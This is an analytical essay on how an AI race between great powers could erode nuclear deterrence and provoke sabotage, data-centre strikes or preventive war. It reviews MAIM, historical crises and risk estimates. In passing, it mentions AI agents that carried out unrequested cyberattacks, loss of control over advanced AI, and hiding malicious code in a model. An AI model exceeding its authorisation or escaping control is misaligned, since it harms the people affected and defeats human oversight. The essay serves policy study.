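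| Shoot down missiles | Add cheap decoys, use missiles that swerve unpredictably, send bombs by underwater drone, hide them near targets in advance |

Random choice also helps. If a general picks a launcher's next hiding place by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the result from the information it has. As an even simpler safeguard, each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if an attack appears to have destroyed the country.

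Winter-Levy and Lalwani broadly agree with Fearon but are less certain. Submarines, they note, are so hard to detect that two sometimes collide underwater. Yet the US Navy became fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The navy never came close to being able to destroy them all at once, but the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. China's submarines also have to pass through known chokepoints, whereas American ones sail straight into the open ocean. The United States would therefore find it easier than China to tolerate a rival's lead in AI.

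### Would more data and computing power solve the problem?

In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that early in the 21st century it would be possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that such predictions keep failing because of problems that better computers cannot solve. Lin (2025) sets out Geist's two main reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*.

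Data can be wrong because an enemy planted it or a sensor is faulty. An analyst needs some theory of which reports to ignore, and cannot get one by collecting more reports of doubtful quality.

The other reason is computational complexity, or how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with its size. If each object on a screen could be a real launcher or a decoy, ten objects have 1,024 combinations and a hundred have about 10³⁰. A good program does not have to check every combination, but for the hardest problems of this kind, nobody knows a method that avoids explosive growth. Adding sensors rules out some wrong interpretations of the battlefield, but it also gives the computer more data to reconcile.

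Lin identifies two limits to this argument. The mathematical result applies to the worst case, and real battlefields may be easier. An approximate solution may also take far less computing than a perfect one. Approximation would help an attacker little against submarines, because a method that found nine out of ten would leave one with perhaps a hundred or more warheads. It could help more against mobile launchers, because an attacker that knows roughly where a launcher is can bombard the whole area. AI could therefore make a strike more practical just by shrinking the area to search. Geist calls some of these problems impossible to compute, but Winter-Levy doesn't go that far.

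Geist's point about deception seems stronger. The trailing state knows where its launchers are and can test its decoys against its own sensors, while the attacker has to guess at both. AI could improve the decoys as well as the search. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, from Perry World House, summarises Geist's view by describing AI as a "fog of war machine". But the leading state would have the better AI, and Geist cannot show how large a lead the trailing state's advantages would offset.

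### How a large lead could still break deterrence

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that high costs have protected nuclear forces more than the laws of physics. In his example, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always overwhelm the defence. But engineers' work makes up much of the price of military hardware. If AI did that work and an interceptor cost only $100,000, the leading state could cheaply offset every missile its rival added.

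Pimpale thinks a state with such an advantage could pursue several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would search for the faint wakes of submarines, lasers would search down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow any submarines they found. The same radar would locate mobile launchers. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would target any missiles that survived. More accurate warheads could also be much smaller, so Pimpale suggests that a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. That could weaken leaders' moral resistance to ordering one.

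His figures do not quite support his conclusion. He expects AI to cut costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, but his example needs a hundredfold cut. Equal prices might be enough for a leading state that was also much richer, but decoys cost far less than missiles and would give the advantage back to the attacker. The satellites and interceptors would also take years to build and launch, in full view of the rival.

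A combination of imperfect measures could be more dangerous than any one of them. Suppose a first strike destroys 90% of 600 warheads and a missile defence stops half of the rest. Thirty would still get through, which no sane government would risk. If the strike destroys 99% and the defence stops 90% of the rest, fewer than one gets through on average. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe a long dispute over the cases in between. Most academics think that even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would deter any attack. The US government has long tried to limit the damage it would suffer, because it regards losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A trailing state could not be sure which view a future president would take, so it might become afraid long before its deterrent had failed.

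Speed could matter as much as cost, because the trailing state's countermeasures work only if it adopts them before its rival exploits the weakness. Winter-Levy warns that the most dangerous advances might also be the hardest to see. For example, a new model might find launchers in satellite pictures and intercepted signals that the leading state already collects, without new sensors. He also thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to threaten a rival's command systems, though he finds their likely effect very uncertain. Even a brief delay in sending launch orders could give an attacker time to find and destroy more weapons. But nobody could test such an attack on the real networks without seeming to start a war, and British submarines would still carry their sealed letters of instruction.

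All this assumes that people can foresee what a superintelligent system might do. Fearon argues that physics, randomness and complexity would set some limits, but admits that he has no good answer if AI could brainwash the people who control the weapons. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They suggest that humans trying to judge whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas wondering how people could defeat them.

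They are right that no list of countermeasures can cover methods nobody has imagined, but the gorilla comparison is not evidence of how likely such methods are. The leading state's government would also understand them little better than its rival's would. Lalwani asks us to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to risk American cities on a claim that no person could check. That seems almost unthinkable today, but it might seem less so after the same system had been right about everything else for years.

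### A deterrent that seems about to fail

A government that trusts its nuclear deterrent can tolerate losing the AI race. But if it expects that deterrent to fail within two years, it has a reason to act before then, much as Japan did when its oil was running out. Nuclear weapons could therefore keep the peace for most of the race and then make its last stage more dangerous. Kreps and colleagues point out that fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike is unrealistic.

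The attack would probably be limited, as Katzke and Futerman expect, because the leading state could still retaliate with its own nuclear weapons. The trailing state could damage data centres or the satellites that track its launchers, and count on its nuclear deterrent to limit the response, even if that deterrent was about to fail. Once the deterrent failed, the trailing state would lose this option, so it would have a reason to act early.

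Fearon also doubts that a leading state would launch a planned first strike just because its odds had improved, since the gains would rarely be worth the risk. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. A weakened deterrent might cause no trouble in a quiet year but prove disastrous during a confrontation over Taiwan.

### Repairing the deterrent

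Before it considered attacking, a trailing state would try to make its forces safer, most obviously by building more warheads and launchers. China has built more than 300 missile silos since about 2020, largely for reasons unrelated to AGI. NDU Press' *WMD* (2025) already predicts that the three-sided build-up among the great powers will bring a new arms race and more unstable crises. Extra silos would help for a while, but if Pimpale is right about costs, the leading state could eventually offset them for less than its rival spent on them.

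A quicker measure is launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report incoming missiles. This could defeat even a perfect disarming strike if the sensors and orders worked, but it would leave a government only minutes to decide whether the warning was real. If we assume, for illustration, a 1% chance each year that a false alarm leads to a launch, the chance of at least one such launch over twenty years is about 18%. A state might use AI to speed up its warnings, but Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that developers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks because there are no large sets of real ones. Operators might also trust the system too much to question it.

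Governments could also give more people, or machines, the power to launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a state worried about AI-guided assassination might let more officials order a strike, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless somebody cancels it at regular intervals. They also describe a weak state threatening to set off a hidden stockpile on its own soil, in the hope that the nuclear winter would ruin its enemy too. No missile defence could stop that, but one technical fault or rebellious officer could cause a catastrophe.

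Horowitz gives reasons to expect more caution. Armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to control them, so neither has much reason to hand a launch decision to an unreliable program. The US Air Force planned to keep a crew on its B-21 bomber partly because it would carry nuclear weapons, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz expects a state's choices to depend mainly on its confidence in its second strike, with less confident states more likely to take dangerous risks with automation.

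How much time a trailing state thinks it has probably matters too. Quieter submarines, better decoys and deeper bunkers make a force harder to destroy without forcing anyone to decide faster, but they take years to build. A government could adopt launch on warning or delegate launch authority much sooner, especially if it already had the sensors. A state that believed it had only months would therefore be drawn to these faster measures, which are also the most prone to accidents.

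### Star Wars and the war scare of 1983

The Soviet Union faced a possible threat to its deterrent in the 1980s. On 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan called for defences that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative explored lasers and other weapons, some based in space, that might destroy missiles in flight. Within days the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the Americans of trying to disarm his country. Even a defence that could not stop a full Soviet attack might stop the few missiles left after an American first strike.

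Soviet leaders were already nervous in 1983. Their intelligence services had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack since 1981, and the United States was about to place missiles in West Germany that Soviet officials feared could reach Moscow within about ten minutes. On 26 September, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the warning to be a malfunction and reported it as one. In November, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer to rehearse the procedures for using nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

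Historians disagree about how close this came to war. The American intelligence review of 1990 concluded that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Some historians doubt that Soviet leaders ever expected an imminent attack. Reagan's programme had barely begun and had produced no weapons, so it cannot have been the main cause of the scare, but it added to a wider Soviet fear that the Americans wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

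The Soviet leadership chose to repair its deterrent. In 1985 it approved a large set of its own missile-defence and space projects, some of which weapons designers had wanted for years. Soviet scientists meanwhile argued that decoys, extra warheads and faster-burning rockets could defeat an American shield for a fraction of its cost, and their view gradually prevailed. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev still refused deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless Reagan limited his missile-defence programme to laboratory research. A few months later Gorbachev dropped this condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which helped make his wider retreat possible.

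The Soviet Union had also been developing an automated backup nuclear command system called Perimeter since the 1970s, and it entered service in about 1985. Accounts differ, but according to Horowitz, most describe a system that would contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack and, if nobody answered, pass launch authority to local commanders. It was partly meant to calm leaders, who had less reason to fire on a doubtful warning if they trusted it to retaliate after their deaths. Automation can therefore reduce the pressure to launch early while adding a new way for a war to start by accident.

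Russia still responds to missile defence by developing new kinds of weapon. In 2018 Vladimir Putin unveiled Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a warhead across an ocean, travelling underwater to avoid missile defences. Fearon attributes it partly to Russian worries about American defences.

The Soviet case supports Fearon's view that states find countermeasures, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The American shield depended on large tests and future space launches that Moscow could observe, and it never came close to working. Soviet leaders were alarmed at first, but they had about four years to become convinced that cheap countermeasures would be enough. A government that feared an intelligence explosion might have to decide how to respond before its scientists could reassure it.

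## What could the trailing state do short of war?

The Soviet Union had several years to find an answer to Reagan's missile shield. A trailing state with less time could try to catch up with its rival, or slow it down, without going to war. The options range from stealing the rival's models to openly bombing a few of its data centres.

A delay matters more when the lead is small. Chinese models are about seven months behind, so an attack that delayed American laboratories by six months would nearly close the gap if Chinese laboratories kept working. It would achieve much less against a three-year lead. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, counts only sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months.

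### Stealing and copying

The trailing state could steal the leading state's finished model by copying its files, which would give it the product of years of research and billions of dollars' worth of hardware. This would narrow the gap at once, though it wouldn't slow the leading state. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney judged in April 2025 that China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to.

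The benefit of stealing the leader's AI models would soon fade as the leader developed better ones. The trailing state would also need chips to run the stolen models, and Delaney notes that a shortage of computing power might keep China from competing even with the same models.

Governments rarely fight over espionage, and a theft may go unnoticed for years. Tightening security in response may be more dangerous, because a trailing state whose spies were shut out of the laboratories would have to guess how far behind it was. Washington has also not made clear how it would respond to theft or sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls this a significant gap and recommends committing to specific responses, such as sanctions.

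A state that plans to follow the leader closely also has a reason not to sabotage it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that an attack might seem counterproductive to Beijing if that were its plan. Destroying American laboratories would also destroy the research Beijing hoped to take.

### Racing with fewer precautions

A trailing state could skip safety tests, release models sooner or let AI do more of its research with less supervision. This might gain it weeks or months, though nobody knows how many, and the leading state could cancel the gain by doing the same. Foreign analysts would notice a hurried release but probably not that tests had been skipped.

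An accident in such a race could do far more harm than the bombing of a data centre. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of the researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least a 50% chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. A state that seemed about to lose control of its AI would frighten its neighbours and its rival. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect even allies to be gravely concerned. A trailing state that gave up caution could therefore make itself a target for sabotage.

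### Pressure on the chip supply

AI programmes need a steady supply of new chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the best ones, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block these supply chains for months or years. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022. China has some leverage through its exports of rare earths, which many electronic and military products need. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on these exports, then suspended them for a year under a trade truce.

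An embargo works slowly because the chips already in data centres keep running. Suppose the leading state has five units of computing power, the trailing state has one, and both amounts double each year. If the leading state could get no new chips for two years while the trailing state kept making its own, the leading state would still have five units and the trailing state would have four. If both relied on Taiwan and lost its output, the ratio would stay at five to one.

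China would gain most from disrupting Taiwan's chip output once Chinese factories could make good chips in large numbers. It would gain less as TSMC expanded production in Arizona. For now, a blockade would also hurt Chinese companies that depend on Taiwanese components.

Economic pressure is impossible to hide, and how far it escalates depends on the method. Refusing to sell minerals would probably lead to a trade dispute. A naval blockade of Taiwan would be an act of war, and American ships might try to break it.

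### Covert sabotage

A trailing state could sabotage a rival without hacking or damaging equipment. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes how a foreign state could use propaganda to inflame local opposition to data centres and to the electricity and water projects that serve them. Such a campaign would take time, but officials would struggle to tell it apart from genuine anger.

Technical sabotage would often delay a project only briefly. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute analysis, developers monitor a model closely during training and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. AI hardware is harder to attack as a whole than the Natanz centrifuges were because it is more varied and has many owners.

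Sabotage might do more lasting damage by undermining trust. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or just claim that it had. American commanders might then hesitate to use the model, at least until engineers could rule out the threat.

A state that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. But Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide or deny may do less damage.

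### Open strikes on data centres

Iran has already attacked large data centres openly. In March 2026, early in its war with the United States and Israel, its drones hit Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In July, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), Iran announced a cruise missile attack on the Bahrain site. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Amazon's Bahrain region was still effectively offline about six months after the drone strikes. Amazon also could not recover data from one of its three zones in the Emirates.

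Drones can evidently put a data centre out of service for at least half a year. Amazon said it could not restore data held only in the damaged zone in the Emirates, but customers with copies elsewhere could continue. An AI developer that stored its models in several places would likewise lose computing power but not its research. The Gulf sites were also close to Iran, and Amazon had many others.

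A strike on the American or Chinese mainland would be much harder. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Governments might also protect the most important sites. The Emirates is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. But Hendrycks and Khoja think the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily.

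A state hit by missiles would know who had fired them, and its government would face great pressure to respond. The most extreme attack Delaney considers is a nuclear explosion high above the United States. It could damage electronics across the continent and set AI back by years, but hardly anyone would regard it as short of war.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some analysts think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* and called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

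The main claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, because a rival that built and controlled superintelligence could dominate them, and a rival that lost control of it could endanger everyone. They would prefer to disable the rival's project before either could happen. If each state knows that the others will do this, none should try to seize a monopoly.

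The trailing state could start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally hostilities beyond the AI industry. This gradual approach would give the target a chance to stop. The clearest trigger for the attacks would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers.

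Hendrycks and his co-authors think this arrangement would take effort to keep stable. Governments would need to discuss which projects they would attack, agree on ways to inspect one another's work, and avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals could no longer disrupt them.

Delaney reduces the argument to three claims, all of which must be true. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence, it must be willing to attack to prevent this, and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default but calls their stability uncertain.

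### Why threats of sabotage might fail

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find that it lacks most of what makes nuclear threats effective.

| Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by AI sabotage |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger | AI advances in small steps |
| Sensors can detect incoming missiles | A rival may hide its project or the abilities of its models |
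| The victim knows who attacked | An attacker could imitate another state's methods |
| Some weapons will survive a first strike | The means of retaliation might not survive |
| Retaliation is almost certain to do great damage | Sabotage may fail, and the victim can rebuild |
| The weapons cannot launch themselves | Developers may lose control of advanced AI |
| Both sides understand the threat | Governments have not adopted the idea |

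The most serious difficulty is the lack of a clear trigger. MIRI argues that automation of AI research will increase smoothly, so a state could keep making small advances without giving its rival a good reason to attack. A model that is better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and they can improve it after training, so a foreign government would find the model's abilities even harder to judge.

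Inspections would help, but MIRI considers the plan for getting them circular. A government would threaten sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but it would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Sabotage would also have to be very reliable to deter a government that expected a huge reward. Suppose a government's project costs a tenth of what success would be worth. If sabotage halved the chance of success from 60% to 30%, the expected benefit would still be three times the cost. To deter the government, sabotage would have to cut the chance below 10%. In two tabletop exercises described in MIRI's analysis, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, but this only slowed their progress. A stronger deterrent would require threats against targets outside AI, which would carry a greater risk of war.

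Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr think MAIM could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In the Cold War, a government with a secure second strike could wait if it doubted a warning. Under MAIM, it has to act before its rival reaches superintelligence, because the rival may then be able to prevent the sabotage altogether. A nervous government therefore has reason to attack early on poor evidence.

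### How well the defence holds up

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. A frightened state might attack its rival's AI programme even if nobody had proposed MAIM, so they would prefer agreed warnings and inspections to an uncoordinated scramble. They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation, because MAIM works by disrupting a project before it succeeds, and a wrecked training run is a setback whether or not the victim knows who wrecked it. This deals with the doubts about attribution and surviving a first strike, but not with the victim's ability to rebuild.

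Supporters of deterrence argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no state has taken down its power grid. But vague threats have not stopped less serious intrusions, and American agencies have reported Chinese hackers inside the networks of power and water companies. This helps the critics' case because progress in AI is likely to consist of many steps that each look too small to justify an attack.

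They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react. Some of their critics think it could take days or weeks. Even on the longer estimate, a government would have to notice the recursion, decide that it mattered and choose a response before it was too late to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they make the weaker claim that threats of sabotage could force a racing state to spend time and money on protection, and could give both governments a reason to negotiate. MIRI may also undervalue delay. A trailing state does not need to stop its rival permanently if it can use the delay to catch up, although its rival would then have a reason to sabotage it in return.

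The claim of a stable balance holds up less well, because the measures that make sabotage a credible threat also make it tempting. Delaney recommends remote data centres to supporters of MAIM because attacks on them would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. In the formula for preventive war, an exposed and isolated target raises an attack's chance of success and lowers its cost. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects instead became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

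MIRI would set the trigger earlier, at advanced chipmaking or the concentration of computing power. Governments could monitor these more easily, but they would have to give up or postpone many benefits of AI. Mazarr would rather have each side promise restraint and make its AI industry resilient to attack.

### How a limited action could grow

A government may not know whether an attack has happened. Suppose one in 20 serious data-centre failures is sabotage, and investigators correctly identify 90% of the sabotage but also blame sabotage for 10% of the accidents. Only about a third of the failures they blamed on sabotage would actually be sabotage. A government on bad terms with its rival might still believe every accusation.

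Even with clear evidence of an attack, the victim might misidentify the attacker. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. Washington might blame Beijing for a Russian operation, or blame a government for an attack by AI agents acting on their own, like the OpenAI agents that carried out unrequested cyberattacks in 2026.

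Retaliation in kind might not deter a losing state, which Mueller compares to a chess player who might gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If China and the United States each destroyed one of the other's leading AI laboratories, a trailing China might regard the exchange as a success. The United States would then have a reason to hit something China valued more, such as a military base. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review even left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

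A crisis over Taiwan could remove much of the remaining restraint. Delaney notes that missile attacks on American data centres, which seem extreme in peacetime, would look less so once the two countries were fighting. Mueller adds that either side might hit AI sites in such a war to weaken the other's forces or economy, even if AI did not help cause the war.

Each side might also think the other was planning more than it was, and respond accordingly. Beijing might blockade Taiwan to force political concessions, and Washington might take the blockade as an attempt to cut off its supply of chips. American cyberattacks on Chinese data centres might look to Beijing like preparation for a war over the island.

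### Khrushchev's shortcut in Cuba

In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev took a great risk to close a gap in power without fighting by putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union had at most a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, while the Americans had around 200 long-range missiles on land, more on submarines and well over a thousand bombers. The Soviet Union would need years to build enough long-range missiles, but it already had plenty of shorter-range ones that could reach American cities from Cuba.

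The plan called for 40 missile launchers, which would have roughly doubled or tripled the number the Soviet Union had within range of the United States. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government after the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and historians disagree about which aim mattered more. Khrushchev hoped to keep the missiles secret until they were ready and then announce them in November. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, later recalled warning him that the missiles would cause a political explosion in the United States.

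An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, before most of the missiles were ready. This gave the Americans a reason to attack quickly. President Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb the sites, but an air force general admitted that he could not guarantee bombing would destroy every missile. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October. American intelligence did not know that the Soviet forces already had nuclear warheads on the island, including nearly a hundred for short-range weapons that could be used against an invasion.

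Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev fully controlled events. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission and killed its pilot. The next day, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Khrushchev won some concessions but did not close the gap. His colleagues removed him from office in 1964, and Cuba was one of their complaints. The Soviet Union then built long-range missiles at home and roughly caught up with the United States in numbers by about 1970.

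A state behind in AI might try a similar shortcut, perhaps by building a secret data centre in a friendly country. As in Cuba, the most dangerous time would be after the rival discovered the project but before it was finished. A peaceful way out might also be harder, because American ships and aircraft could watch the Soviet missiles leave, but nobody could easily check that a state had deleted every copy of a stolen model.

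### What states without nuclear weapons could do

Most countries have little influence over the AI race. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and have produced all fifty top-ranked models. Buying chips brings other countries little independence. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips were known.

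The trailing state's easiest choice is to align with a leading state, but this can make it a target. The Gulf states invited American companies to build data centres, and Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes how drone damage to Amazon's sites is testing the region's multibillion-dollar AI ambitions.

Countries that supply essential parts could bargain together. The Netherlands makes chipmaking machines, Japan makes machines and materials, and South Korea makes memory chips. In exchange for continued supply, they could demand guaranteed access to the best AI models or limits on their military use. But these countries depend on the United States for their defence, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China under American pressure.

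The Arab oil embargo of 1973 shows what such a group could achieve. Oil prices roughly quadrupled within months, but the United States did not abandon Israel. Importing countries responded by building reserves and finding other suppliers. An AI supply cartel might have even less time to use its power if AI helped the leading state design substitutes.

Other states could obstruct the leading state by refusing it data-centre sites, electricity, minerals or access to their markets. A small country acting alone would rarely cause much delay, because companies could go elsewhere. It would also risk losing access to the best AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that such a state could lack frontier AI for its cyber defence while attackers still had tools nearly as good as frontier AI.

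## How likely is a preventive attack, on the estimates, models and simulations so far?

A state trailing in the AI race could steal its rival's models, or sabotage or bomb its data centres. Some researchers have tried to judge how likely a government would be to use force by weighing the conditions for an attack or estimating the probability of each step towards one. Others have built mathematical models of the race, or had people and AI systems role-play it.

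### A low estimate with conditions attached

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider the probability of war over AGI low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the four variables in their framework:

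- The expected shift in power. The pressure to attack is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a quick, lasting lead for whoever gets AGI first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a rival has time to catch up.
- How well an attack would work. If AGI depends on a few enormous data centres, destroying them might stop it. Spare capacity at dispersed and hardened sites would make an attack less useful.
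- What an attack would cost. The greatest danger is a general war, which could destroy the attacker as surely as the defeat it feared.
- Whether conflict looks inevitable. A state has more reason to attack now if it expects its rival to attack later, or to make extreme demands once it is stronger.

Burdette and Demelash think leaders might gamble on war if they expected to lose power permanently to an enemy committed to destroying them, and also thought that force would prevent this without starting a general war. A government could hold one or two of these beliefs, and be very worried, but still have good reason to stay at peace. Few governments are likely to hold all of them, which probably explains much of why the estimate is low.

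The finding about monopolies means that the state most likely to attack may be the one already ahead. A leading state with AGI would know that the technology worked, while a trailing state would have to act on a forecast. The leading state might also expect its AI to make an attack more effective and retaliation easier to survive. Its position would then be more like that of Israel and the United States when they bombed weaker countries' nuclear sites. A trailing state that is considering a preventive attack might therefore also have to fear one if it races to catch up.

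### The trouble with convincing leaders

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. They could explain how powerful AGI might be, which would make a preventive attack more likely if Burdette and Demelash are right. Or they could mostly keep quiet and hope that AGI brings stability when it arrives. Clark expects most people to immediately reject keeping quiet, but doesn't think their reaction settles the question.

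Suppose, for illustration, that leaders who expect a decisive shift in power would attack in 20% of cases, and other leaders in 1%. The overall chance of an attack would then be about 3% if one in ten leaders expected such a shift and about 14% if seven in ten did, even with the same technology.

Silence also has dangers, because a government that discovered the problem late would have less time to negotiate or protect its nuclear forces, and might turn to quick, accident-prone measures such as launch on warning. The heads of AI companies already describe their technology publicly as decisive, so silence is hardly possible now.

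A safer approach might be to make attacks less rewarding, whatever leaders believe. Burdette and Demelash suggest making data centres and their power supplies more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller suggest adding defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that losing the race would be less frightening.

### Delaney's more worried estimate

Delaney estimates the probability of the three claims behind deterrence by sabotage. The estimates are about 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States developed superintelligence, about 60% that it would then sabotage or attack American AI, and about 60% that the United States would back down in response.

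Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, would stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. Cyberattacks count as sabotage and the crisis ends with American restraint, so this is not the probability of war. The same figures give about a 17% chance of the more dangerous outcome, in which China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down. Even then, the United States might just move its work to hardened underground sites and continue.

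Lowering each of these judgements by 20 percentage points would reduce the 25% to 8%, and raising each by 20 points would increase it to 58%. The three claims also affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might not see the danger in time. Washington might also dismiss a real threat as a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence.

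Delaney and the RAND researchers are partly estimating different things, so a 25% chance of successful coercion is compatible with a low chance of war. Their main disagreement seems to be over whether governments will expect AI to be decisive. In a separate post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney estimates a more than 50% chance that a state with sole control of superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Burdette and Demelash think the risk is higher if leaders believe something like this.

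One reader of the post put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%, mainly because nuclear retaliation is hard to prevent, and expected governments to be sceptical too. Another thought superintelligence would look mostly like a harmless commercial product while its military uses grew gradually. If either is right about how governments will see AI, few governments will consider an attack.

### What the race models leave out

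*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two identical countries. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI, and the winner receives a payoff A while the loser receives a smaller payoff B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still wins with probability x, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

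If one country accelerates and its rival does not, the first gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The table shows one country's expected payoff, using invented values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 25% for x. With these values, the gain is 2 before subtracting c.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if c is 1 | Payoff if c is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerates | Baseline | 7 | 5 |
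| Baseline | Accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 5 | 3 |

If the shared cost is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, but both would get 6 instead of 5 if they both held back. If the cost is 3, a country should hold back as long as its rival does. But if the rival accelerates, the country bears the shared cost anyway, so it should accelerate too, however large the cost.

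In the model, telling leaders that AGI is dangerous to everyone may be a partial way out of Clark's trap, because it raises c and makes restraint more attractive, whereas telling them that AGI is powerful raises A and encourages a race. Warning of the danger also carries some risk, because a government that fears its rival will lose control of an AI has another reason to attack.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries earn returns from ordinary AI in each round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if a steady pace earns high returns in the meantime and AGI seems far off. In the example with a cost of 1, if each country fixes its pace at the start and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, a steady pace has to earn only about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 1 more. An agreement could therefore become hardest to keep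 when AGI is close.

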